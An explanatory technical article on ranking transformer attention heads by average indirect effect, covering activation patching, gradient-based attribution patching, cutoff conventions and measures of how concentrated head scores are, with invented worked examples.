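# Ranking attention heads by average indirect effect, and why few heads score high

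## Computing the average indirect effect of a head

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it the outputs of its attention heads and of a feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads are the units that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, which can be ranked by average indirect effect (AIE). A head's AIE measures how much its output from prompts that show a task clearly raises, on average, the model's probability of the right answer when inserted into prompts that don't.

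Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave the score the form that most later work uses. They wanted to know which heads carry information about the task's identity during in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The score's name comes from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case the output of a single head.

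### From prompts to a score

The method uses a collection of simple tasks, each a list of input-answer pairs, such as words and their opposites, countries and their capitals, or singular nouns and their plurals. Each prompt shows ten pairs from a task and ends with a query, an input whose answer the model has to supply. Todd and colleagues keep a prompt only if the model ranks the right answer first. They also drop any task on which the model, given ten examples, does no better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, beat that baseline on 18 of the tasks they used for scoring, all of which have answers that do not appear in the prompt. The prompts that remain are the clean prompts: their examples show the task correctly, and the model answers their queries correctly.

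For each task they run 100 of these clean prompts and record what every head adds to the residual stream at the last token, the position from which the model predicts the answer. Write $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$, and $P_t$ for the set of clean prompts for task $t$. The head's mean output on the task is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

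Because the 100 prompts have different queries, averaging a head's output over them tends to remove what is specific to one query and keep what the prompts share, including both the task and the prompt's layout. If a head only produced "cold" when the query was "hot", its mean output would contain little of that answer. The score therefore tends to favor heads that carry the task over heads that carry a specific answer.

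Todd and colleagues then make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples. Suppose a clean prompt pairs hot with cold, big with small and tall with short, then asks about "clean". Its corrupted version might pair hot with short, big with cold and tall with small, and end on the same query. The words and layout stay the same, but the answers no longer match their inputs. A model can still guess some tasks from these wrong examples. On six representative tasks, GPT-J was tested on queries it answers correctly from clean examples. It still got 39.1% right after the shuffle, compared with 5.5% when it saw the query alone. A head's score therefore measures the gain beyond what the model already achieves with the shuffled examples.

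The central step is activation patching, which means overwriting one component's activation in one run with a value from elsewhere. The model processes a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ once untouched and once with a single head's last-token output replaced by that head's mean for the task. Later layers then recompute with the altered residual stream. The resulting change in the probability of the right answer $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE, on that prompt:

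$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$ given $\tilde p$. If an answer has several tokens, only the first is used. This probability also limits the size of the effect. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.4 on the corrupted prompt, every head's effect on that prompt must lie between −0.4 and 0.6.

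The AIE is the average of these effects, taken in two steps. The first step averages over the $n_t$ corrupted prompts of task $t$, which gives the head's mean effect $E_t$ on that task:

$$E_t(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p_i).$$

The second step averages those means over all $m$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{E_1(a_{\ell j}) + \dots + E_m(a_{\ell j})}{m}.$$

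Todd and colleagues use 25 corrupted prompts per task, so in GPT-J each head's AIE is an average of 450 differences in probability (18 tasks × 25 prompts). Averaging within tasks first gives every task the same weight, however many prompts it has. Repeating the calculation for every head in every layer takes one model run per head per corrupted prompt. Sorting the heads from highest to lowest AIE then gives the ranking. The function vector for a task is the sum of the top heads' mean outputs $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. Adding this vector while the model processes an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task.

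The formulas don't require worked examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, applied them to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they tried three other kinds of uninformative prompt: a string of unrelated tokens about as probable under the model as the instruction, a passage of ordinary text of similar length and probability, and an instruction for a different task. They used each kind with both short and long instructions and averaged the effects over the six combinations. The top heads barely changed with the kind of uninformative prompt or the length of the instruction.

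### A worked ranking

The invented numbers below are the probabilities of the right answer on four corrupted prompts, two for an antonym task and two for a country–capital task. The first column of figures comes from a run with no head patched, and each of the others comes from a run with one head patched.

| Corrupted prompt | No patch | Head A patched | Head B patched | Head C patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
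| Antonym 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Antonym 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Capital 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Capital 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Subtracting the unpatched column from each of the others gives the CIEs. For head A they are 0.06 and 0.04 on the antonym prompts, which average to 0.05, and 0.08 and 0.02 on the capital prompts, which also average to 0.05. Its AIE is the mean of the two task averages, 0.05. The same arithmetic for the other heads gives this ranking:

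| Rank | Head | Mean CIE, antonym | Mean CIE, capital | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | C | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

An AIE of 0.05 is about as high as real scores go. The top head in GPT-J scores roughly 0.053, or about five percentage points of probability.

Head B has a larger effect on antonyms than head A has on either task, but it ranks second because it has no effect on capitals. With 18 tasks instead of two, a head that helped with only one would have its score divided by 18. An AIE ranking over many tasks therefore favours heads that help with many of them, and a researcher interested in one task can rank heads by the inner average instead. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) compared AIE with a gradient-based way of choosing heads, using function vectors for instructions. When a single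 set of heads had to serve every task, only the vectors from the gradient-based set could do capitalization and translation in any meaningful way. When each task had its own ranking, the two methods reached comparable accuracy.

Head C has a negative score, which means that patching its output from prompts where the model succeeds into a corrupted run makes the right answer less likely. Some heads have this effect consistently, though a few small negative scores are bound to occur by chance among several hundred heads. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such heads in three small models from the open Pythia family, using two families of rules for labelling pairs of digits A or B. Wang first selected heads whose contribution depended on the example labels, then tested each one on pairs of prompts that shared a query but demonstrated different rules. Across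 the six combinations of model and rule family, 81 head-task pairs passed the threshold for a sizeable effect. The head supported the correct label in 54 of them and suppressed it in 27. Wang measured only a head's direct effect on the output, so the one-in-three share does not transfer to an AIE ranking, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the negative end of the ranking as noise.

In a full ranking, head C would be at the very bottom, below the many heads that score near zero. A list of top heads never includes such a head, however strong its effect. Sorting by absolute value would move the strongest suppressors up, but the top heads would then be a mix of helpful and harmful ones, and summing their outputs would make a poor function vector.

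### Choosing the cutoff

Todd and colleagues chose how many top-ranked heads to use in a function vector by testing different numbers on GPT-J. They built vectors from more and more of these heads, added each vector to prompts that contained only a query, and measured accuracy on the 18 tasks. For most tasks, the gains began to level off at around ten heads, though some tasks kept improving with more. They used ten heads for GPT-J and, for larger models, increased the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. The last column below shows the numbers that strict scaling from GPT-J would have given.

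| Model | Layers × heads per layer | All heads | Heads kept | Share kept | Number at GPT-J's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 × 16 | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 × 64 | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | 63 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 114 |

The share of heads kept ranges from just under 2% to just over 3%. Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX each keep 50 heads, although Llama 2 13B has little more than half as many to choose from. The researchers chose these cutoffs, since the AIE formula sets no boundary between the tenth head and the eleventh. They were guided by how well the heads' summed outputs steer GPT-J, which levels off as more heads are added, rather than by a gap in the AIE scores.

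Later work turned the choice into a convention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, renamed the AIE the "FV score" and took the top 2% of heads as their representative set, citing Todd and colleagues for the figure. They studied twelve models with between 48 and 1,200 heads, so 2% meant one head in the smallest model and 24 in the model with the most heads. When they removed heads to measure the effect, they varied the share from 1% to 20%. Davidson and colleagues used a fixed number of heads, 20, throughout. Pham and colleagues also kept 20, which is about 3% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 2% in Llama-3.1-8B. They say the field has little consensus on how to define a function vector.

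A published claim that "about 2% of heads" carry a task may only reflect the cutoff someone chose. It is a finding only if the scores drop off near that rank, or if the heads just below the cutoff contribute little to the task.

### Other quantities with the same name

Several papers report an "AIE" that differs from the one above, and the differences can change which heads come out on top.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) uses the same CIE formula but averages over more prompt formats. It takes seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms, cause and effect, and translation, and presents each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. This gives 21 datasets of 50 prompts each, and the AIE is the average over all 21. Todd and colleagues had scored heads on open-ended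 English prompts only. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt ends on an opening bracket and the right answer is a letter, so promoting plausible antonyms doesn't raise a head's score there unless the head's output also helps the model pick the correct option.

Averaging over all three formats can change which head ranks higher. In an invented example, one head has a mean CIE of 0.06 on open-ended English prompts and zero in the other two formats, while another has 0.03 in all three. The first ranks higher on the English prompts alone, but its AIE over all three formats is 0.02, below the second head's 0.03. A head can still get a high AIE without working in every format, since a very large effect in one can make up for no effect in the others. Each patch also normally stays within its own format, so a head can score well in all three while sending a different signal in each. Opiełka and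 colleagues checked for this by patching activations from one format into another, for instance from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, and found the same heads.

A second variant changes the unit of measurement. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, study models that apply numbered rules to known facts, step by step. They work with matched pairs of prompts of equal length. In one kind of pair, the content of the rule that applies moves to a different rule number, so the right continuation changes from one number to another. Each pair then has two tokens of interest, the answer that is right for the clean prompt and the answer that is right for the corrupted one. The measure is the logit difference $\Delta$: the model's raw score for the first token minus its raw score for the second, before the model turns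 scores into probabilities. A head's effect on a pair is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

The numerator is how far the patch moves the logit difference in the corrupted run, and the denominator is how far it would have to move to match the clean run. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1. Nguyen and colleagues call the average over pairs the AIE and rank the heads separately for each kind of corruption. They also define a companion score for the reverse patch, from the corrupted run into the clean one. For the decisions they study, they then test sets of the top 30 heads, about 3% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

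These scores can't be compared directly with those of Todd and colleagues. The top head for choosing a rule in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an AIE above 0.3, measured as a fraction of a gap in logits, while GPT-J's top head has an AIE of about 0.053, measured as a difference in probability. The patched value here also comes from the matching clean prompt instead of a mean over many prompts, so it can contain the specific answer as well as the general task. A head that only carries the right rule number could therefore rank high, whereas the original method would tend to average that information out.

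Dividing by the gap makes easy and hard prompts comparable, but it can produce a misleading average when the corruption barely affects the model. In an invented example, three pairs have gaps of 4.0, 5.0 and 0.02 between the clean and corrupted logit differences, and patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The recoveries are 0.10, 0.10 and 5.0, which average 1.73. That average implies that the head restores 173% of the lost behaviour, although it restored only 10% on the two pairs where the corruption had a substantial effect. If the third gap had been −0.02, the average would have been −1.6, so a change of 0.04 in one prompt's gap would have moved the head from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

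For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues discard every pair with a gap below 0.5. In the example, only the first two pairs remain, and the average is 0.10. With this threshold, a stray shift of 0.10 can contribute a recovery of at most 0.2. Another remedy would be to keep every pair and divide the total shift by the total gap, which here gives 1.00 / 9.02, or about 0.11. But the pairs with the largest gaps would then dominate the result.

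The original AIE doesn't have this problem because it has no denominator. A corrupted prompt on which the model remains nearly certain of the right answer leaves almost no room for improvement, so its CIE is close to zero or negative. Such prompts slightly lower every helpful head's score instead of inflating one head's score.

Wang normalises in the same way and keeps only pairs whose gap exceeds the same threshold of 0.5 nats. The units match because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. A gap of 0.5 means that the corruption changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 1.65. This is a modest requirement, but only 96 to 121 of the 200 pairs in each of Wang's settings met it. Wang's head scores therefore describe behaviour on only about half of the prompts, those where changing the demonstrated rule clearly shifted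 the model towards the new answer.

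## Scoring thousands of heads in large models

Exact patching takes one forward pass (a complete run of the model) per head per corrupted prompt, so patching GPT-J's 448 heads on 450 prompts takes 201,600 passes. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) ranked heads using 200 prompts in which a model must continue an abstract pattern. Patching all 5,120 heads on 200 prompts takes 1,024,000 passes, each through a model more than ten times the size of GPT-J. Computing the heads' mean outputs on clean prompts and the unpatched probabilities takes another 400 passes.

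A patch at the last token changes nothing at earlier positions or in earlier layers, so a program can reduce the computation by storing and reusing those results. The number of patches still grows with every added head and prompt, and it grows much faster for smaller components such as neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a single 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

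### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing the patched runs with a linear estimate. Take the corrupted run and treat the probability of the right answer as a function of one head's output, with the prompt and the model's weights held fixed. For a small change in that output, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] \;\approx\; f(\tilde p)[y] + \big(\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde p)\big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f(\tilde p)[y]}{\partial a_{\ell j}}.$$

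Subtracting the unpatched probability from both sides leaves an estimate of the causal indirect effect:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CIE}}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p) = \big(\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde p)\big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f(\tilde p)[y]}{\partial a_{\ell j}}.$$

The first factor is how far the patch would move the head's output, and the second is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer's probability is to that output. In an invented two-dimensional example, the patch moves the output by (0.5, −0.5) and the gradient is (0.08, −0.02). The estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.08 + (−0.5) × (−0.02) = 0.05. Averaging these estimates the same way as exact effects gives an estimated AIE.

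An exact patch changes the residual stream, so the later layers have to run again for each head. The gradients don't require this because they are all computed on the same unpatched corrupted run. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the model's output back through every head's output, so a single backward pass yields all 5,120 gradients. One forward pass on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt supply the activations. Each head then needs only a subtraction and a dot product.

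A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so each pair of prompts takes the equivalent of four forward passes. For 200 pairs, the total is equivalent to 800 forward passes, about 1,280 times less compute than exact patching of every head in Llama-3.1-70B. The saving grows with the number of patches. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold saving for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1,200 heads, when patching every head at each of 100 token positions.

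The approximation works best when the patch is a small part of the model's computation. Nanda found it decent for single head outputs and poor for the whole residual stream. One can also take the gradient on the clean run instead. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) found largely the same top heads either way in vision-language models.

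### Heads that the estimate misses

Overestimating a head's effect does little harm, because exact patching of the top-ranked heads will correct the estimate. Checking the top 150 heads on 200 prompts takes 30,000 forward passes, about 3% of the exhaustive count. A false negative, a head with a large effect but a small estimate, is harder to catch because it ranks too low to be checked. Kramár and colleagues traced false negatives to two causes and developed a modified method, AtP\*, to reduce them.

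Saturation is one cause of error in gradient estimates of a patch's effect. Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a slight change in the raw scores barely moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But a patch may change the scores by much more. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and the first has a raw score 6 points higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If a patch makes the two scores equal, the first token's weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.015.

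This problem mainly affects patches to queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines the attention weights. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly after such a patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

An AIE patch replaces the head's output, which comes after the head's own softmax, so this repair does not apply to it directly. Saturation can still distort the estimate in the attention weights of later heads or in the final softmax that produces the probabilities. If the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01 and a patch adds 3 to its logit, leaving the other logits alone, its probability rises by 0.16, while the linear estimate is a rise of 0.03. Kramár and colleagues note that a logit difference may suit attribution patching better because it skips the final softmax.

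The other cause is cancellation, where a head can raise the right answer's probability directly while also changing later layers in a way that lowers it. Suppose the direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is −0.09, for a total of 0.01. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.001, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* counters such cancellations with a procedure called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. When the blocked layer carries the opposing effect, the head's direct effect shows up in the estimate. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of these estimates. In an 80-layer model, this adds 80 backward passes per pair of prompts, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results.

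GradDrop's absolute values are a drawback for an AIE ranking because they mix suppressors with helpful heads. GradDrop also helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't recur on the next. Kramár and colleagues recommend the query-key repair without GradDrop for attention components scored over many prompts. Computing the AIE doesn't involve patching queries or keys, so plain attribution patching, followed by exact checks of the top-ranked heads, is a reasonable default.

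Kramár and colleagues check what the list of top-ranked components has missed by setting those components aside and patching random subsets of the rest. In each run, they pick a pair of prompts, include each remaining component with a fixed probability, and patch the whole subset at once. They estimate a component's effect as the average effect of the subsets that included it minus the average effect of those that did not. If these averages are 0.013 and 0.011, the estimate is 0.002.

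A statistical test turns these differences into a bound. It finds the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which it can reject the hypothesis that some unlisted component has an effect of at least $\theta$. The test might show, for example, with 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above $\theta$. If $\theta$ is below the score of the last component on the list, then at that confidence level no unlisted component has a larger effect than a listed one. Each run tests many components together, so over a set of prompts the check takes much less compute than patching 1,024 components one by one on every pair. It assumes that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects.

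### Agreement with exact scores in Llama-3.1-70B

Kramár and colleagues tested how much compute each method needs to find the components with the largest effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. They did not test how closely the estimated effect sizes match the exact ones. Most of their patches also went from the corrupted run into the clean one, the reverse of an AIE patch.

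Pinier and colleagues provide a more direct test. They wanted to know whether the heads that most resemble human brain recordings are also the ones a model relies on. In their task, a model sees three solved examples and then a sequence such as AAABAAA, with words or symbols in place of the letters, and must supply the B. To corrupt a prompt, they redraw the opening part of every sequence at random so that the pattern disappears. They estimate each head's AIE in the usual direction, as a gain in the probability of the right answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, they also run exact patching on single heads, using the same trials.

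The Pearson correlation between the estimated and exact scores was 0.983. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the heads' ranks, was 0.60. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. Two random lists of 150 from 5,120 heads would share about 3% on average.

These figures are consistent with each other if a few heads have large scores and most have scores near zero. The invented scores below, in thousandths of probability, illustrate this.

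| Head | Exact AIE | Estimated AIE | Exact rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 2 | −3 | 5 | 10 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| G | 0 | −1 | 7 | 8 |
| H | −1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| I | −2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| J | −3 | −2 | 10 | 9 |

No estimate is off by more than 5 thousandths. An error of that size cannot move A or B out of the top two, so the top-two lists match completely, but it moves E from fifth place to last. The Pearson correlation is 0.98 because A and B account for nearly all the variation in the scores. The Spearman correlation is 0.60 because it gives the other eight heads the same weight as the top two. Among heads C to J alone, both correlations fall to 0.21.

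The estimate did well at choosing the heads of a function vector on this model. The conventional 2% cutoff would keep 102 of the model's 5,120 heads, and overlaps of 90% and 91% on either side of that number suggest that about ten of them would change. The middle of the ranking is much less reliable, and Pinier and colleagues warn that the full rankings are not interchangeable. Their overlap figures cover only the top of the ranking, so a search for strong suppressors would need a separate check of the bottom.

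The distinction matters for the finding that a head's similarity to brain activity has almost no relation to its patching score. The average Spearman correlation was 0.017 across 17 models. This calculation uses every head's rank, and the scores in the replication models came from attribution patching. Random errors in the ranks tend to pull such a correlation towards zero. But even if they had shrunk it to 60% of its true size, the true value would be only about 0.03, so the finding looks safe. The researchers compared attribution patching with exact patching in only one model, and they do not claim that the estimate is equally accurate in the others. They tested the heads' importance separately by removing them.

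### Screening layers before heads

Another way to save computation is to keep exact patching but apply it to fewer heads. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *HydraHead* with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. They wanted to replace most of its attention heads with a kind that needs less computation, so they had to find the heads the model needs to retrieve a number or code planted in a long text. They first patched all the heads in each layer together, then patched heads one at a time in the layers that passed this screen.

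Tan and colleagues patched corrupted outputs into clean runs, held the outputs of later attention layers at their clean values, and measured the fall in the logit difference, so their score is not an AIE. Their search procedure would also work for an AIE, but the number of patches it saves depends on how the important heads are spread across layers. They identified 29 heads that they called critical for long texts, and ten layers held both critical and replaceable heads. A screen that kept only those ten layers would need 28 + 10 × 16 = 188 patches per prompt, instead of the 448 needed to patch every head. This would save a little over half the patches, far less than using a gradient.

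Screening by layer can also miss heads whose effects cancel out. If one head in a layer raises the right answer's probability by 0.04 and another lowers it by 0.04, patching the whole layer may show almost no effect, and the search would discard both. This is a practical concern because Wang found that a third of the sizeable head-task effects in small Pythia models were suppressive. Kramár and colleagues had tested a similar approach, patching components in blocks and then searching the strongest blocks, and found it less efficient than attribution patching.

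Using fewer prompts can save more computation. Tan and colleagues compared head rankings from small samples with a ranking from 32 samples. The Spearman correlation was already 0.921 with six samples, and it levelled off by twelve. They used eight pairs of prompts for each of five retrieval tests. At eight prompts, exact patching of all 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B would take 40,960 passes instead of about a million. But these retrieval prompts closely resemble one another. An AIE over many tasks needs prompts from each task, so six prompts would be too few for 18 tasks. Tan and colleagues also trust the selected set of heads more than their exact ranks, partly because other heads can compensate for a patched one.

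Numerical precision also affects the ranking. Tan and colleagues report that the 16-bit format fp16 preserves the order of the heads, while bf16, another 16-bit format, can give clearly different heads indistinguishable scores. This is because bf16 covers a wider range of numbers in coarser steps. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart in bf16 and about 0.016 apart in fp16. If two patches raise a logit of 20 by 0.03 and 0.05, both results round back to 20 in bf16, and both heads appear to do nothing. In fp16 the two results stay distinct. Very small gradients can also round to zero, so Pinier and colleagues multiply the quantity they differentiate by a constant before the backward pass and divide it out afterwards.

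## How concentrated the scores are

Attribution patching finds nearly the same top heads as exact patching because a few heads score far above the rest. Researchers often call such a ranking sparse, but they use the word for three separate claims:

- most heads have scores near zero;
- patching a few heads together has the same effect as patching all of them;
- the model fails at the task without those few heads.

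Testing the last claim requires removing heads. The other two can be tested by inserting activations, and neither implies the other. Suppose 40 heads carry the same signal, and patching any one of them fully restores the right answer. Then one head reproduces the full effect, but 40 heads tie for the top score. Conversely, ten heads may score high while hundreds of others each have an effect too small to notice. Most scores are then near zero, but the small effects may add up to a large part of the total, in which case patching the top ten would not reproduce the full effect.

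### Top-k share and effective number

One simple measure of concentration is the share of the total that the $k$ largest scores hold. Write $s_i$ for the AIE of head $i$ in a model with $N$ heads, and $|s_{(1)}|, |s_{(2)}|, \dots$ for the absolute scores in descending order. The top-$k$ share is

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|s_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|s_i|}.$$

The absolute values keep suppressors' negative scores from cancelling helpful heads' positive ones. With signed scores, if the top ten summed to 0.20 and all the others to −0.05, the top ten would make up 133% of the total.

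This measure requires a choice of $k$. The effective number of heads does not:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i}|s_i|\right)^2}{\sum_{i} s_i^2}.$$

If $n$ heads have equal scores and all the others score zero, the formula gives $n$. Unequal scores usually give a non-integer. Multiplying every score by the same constant changes neither measure.

In an invented model with 448 heads, as many as GPT-J, ten heads score 0.02 and the other 438 score 0.0002. The top ten sum to 0.2 and the rest to 0.0876, so the top ten hold 0.2 / 0.2876, or about 70% of the total. The sum of squares is 0.00402, which gives an effective number of heads of 0.2876² / 0.00402, or about 21. Only ten heads stand out, but the 438 tiny scores raise the effective number by about eleven.

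The 438 weak heads together account for 30% of the total score, although each one scores almost nothing. If their effects simply added up, patching all of them together would do more than patching four of the top heads.

Changing only the tail gives very different results:

| Invented scores of 448 heads | Top-ten share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 heads at 0.02, 438 at 0 | 100% | 10 |
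| 10 heads at 0.02, 438 at 0.0002 | 70% | 21 |
| 10 heads at 0.02, 438 at 0.001 | 31% | 92 |
| Random errors around zero (normal distribution) | about 7% | about 285 |
| All heads equal | 2% | 448 |

On a heat map whose darkest shade stands for 0.02, the first three rankings would look almost the same, each with ten dark cells on a pale background. A score of 0.001 is only a twentieth of the way up the colour scale, but 438 such scores add up to more than twice the total of the ten dark cells.

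The row of random errors gives a baseline for heads that have no effect. Some would still score higher than others by chance, and the top ten would hold about three times the share they would hold if all heads scored equally. Random error also makes a concentrated ranking look more spread out. Suppose only ten heads have an effect, of 0.02 each, and the scores of the other 438 are errors with a standard deviation of 0.0005. The absolute values of these errors average 0.0004 and sum to about 0.17. They lower the top-ten share from 100% to about 53% and raise the effective number from 10 to about 34. More prompts would shrink the errors and bring both measures closer to their true values.

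### Separating small effects from chance

A significance test can help separate real effects from such errors, but it has to account for the number of heads tested. If a researcher tests 448 heads that have no effect, each at the 5% level, about 22 will appear significant by chance.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a permutation test to set one threshold for all heads. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the model sees some worked examples, then reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word "moon". They corrupted either the examples' descriptions, the examples' answers or the query. They then patched each head's output from the clean run into the corrupted one and measured the change in the log-probability of the right word.

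The test assumes that no head has a real effect, so patching a head is as likely to lower the log-probability as to raise it. Randomly flipping the signs of the measured effects should then make no systematic difference. Each round multiplies every effect by +1 or −1 at random and records the highest score of any head. Xu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. If no head had an effect, there would be a 5% chance that any head would pass. The test covers only positive effects, so a strong suppressor never counts as significant.

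The flips must apply to separate measurements, such as a head's effects on different prompts, before those measurements are averaged. Flipping the averages would leave the top head's score unchanged in half of the rounds. The threshold would then equal the top score, and no head could exceed it.

Suppose that 448 heads have no effect on average, but each head's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 450 prompts, the standard error of a head's score is about 0.0009. A single head chosen in advance would need a score of about 0.0016 to be significant at the 5% level, while the highest of the 448 scores would need to be about 0.0035.

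In the invented ranking above, the ten heads at 0.02 would easily pass such a threshold. The 438 heads at 0.0002 would fail, although their effects are real and make up 30% of the total. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.0002 would take roughly 300 times as many prompts. A count of significant heads therefore depends partly on the size of the experiment, and the heads that fail may still have small effects.

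Xu and colleagues outlined the significant heads on heat maps for six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but they did not report how many there were. In Llama-3.1-70B, the significant heads were mostly in layers 17 to 40 of 80 when the examples were corrupt, and in later layers when the query was corrupt.

### Scores of single heads

Todd and colleagues published a heat map of AIE in GPT-J, with one cell for each of the model's 448 heads. They outlined the ten heads with the highest AIE, most of them in the early-middle layers, and described them as a small set with high causal influence across many tasks. The map supports that description, but it does not show how much of the total AIE those ten heads account for.

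The top score is about 0.053, so the top ten scores sum to at most about 0.53. If the other 438 heads had an average absolute score of 0.001, about a fiftieth of the top score, their absolute scores would sum to about 0.44. That would be at least 45% of the total, even though most of their cells in the heatmap would look blank.

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) made similar maps for GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B. Their tasks included giving antonyms, finding the negating word in a sentence and marking the words it applies to. They inserted each head's mean output into prompts without examples, instead of prompts with shuffled answers. The high-scoring heads were in the middle to late layers, somewhat later than Todd and colleagues had described for GPT-J. They took the top ten heads in each model, which is 2.2% of the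 heads in GPT-J and 0.9% of the 1,152 in Qwen3-4B. They did not report what share of the total score these heads accounted for in either model.

A histogram is more informative than a heat map because it shows how many heads have each score. Opiełka and colleagues published histograms for Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. In all four models, the distribution of scores peaks at zero and has a long right tail. They call the scores highly sparse and conclude that only a few heads have measurable effects, but they don't give a top-$k$ share or a threshold for what counts as measurable.

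The vertical axis of these histograms is logarithmic. On a linear axis, a bar for one head would be invisible next to a bar for several thousand. The logarithmic axis makes the tail visible but also makes it look fuller than it is. If the axis starts at one head, a bar for 1,000 heads is only three times as tall as a bar for ten.

The lopsided shape is evidence that chance alone doesn't explain the scores. Random errors would fall about equally on both sides of zero, so a long right tail suggests that some heads have real positive effects. The shape is weaker evidence that few heads strongly suppress the right answer, because when that answer already has a low probability, it can't drop much further and scores can't be very negative.

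Pinier and colleagues found a gap between the Pearson and rank correlations for Llama-3.1-70B, which also suggests that there are a few large scores among thousands of small ones. The total of the small scores can't be calculated from this gap.

### Spatial questions in vision-language models

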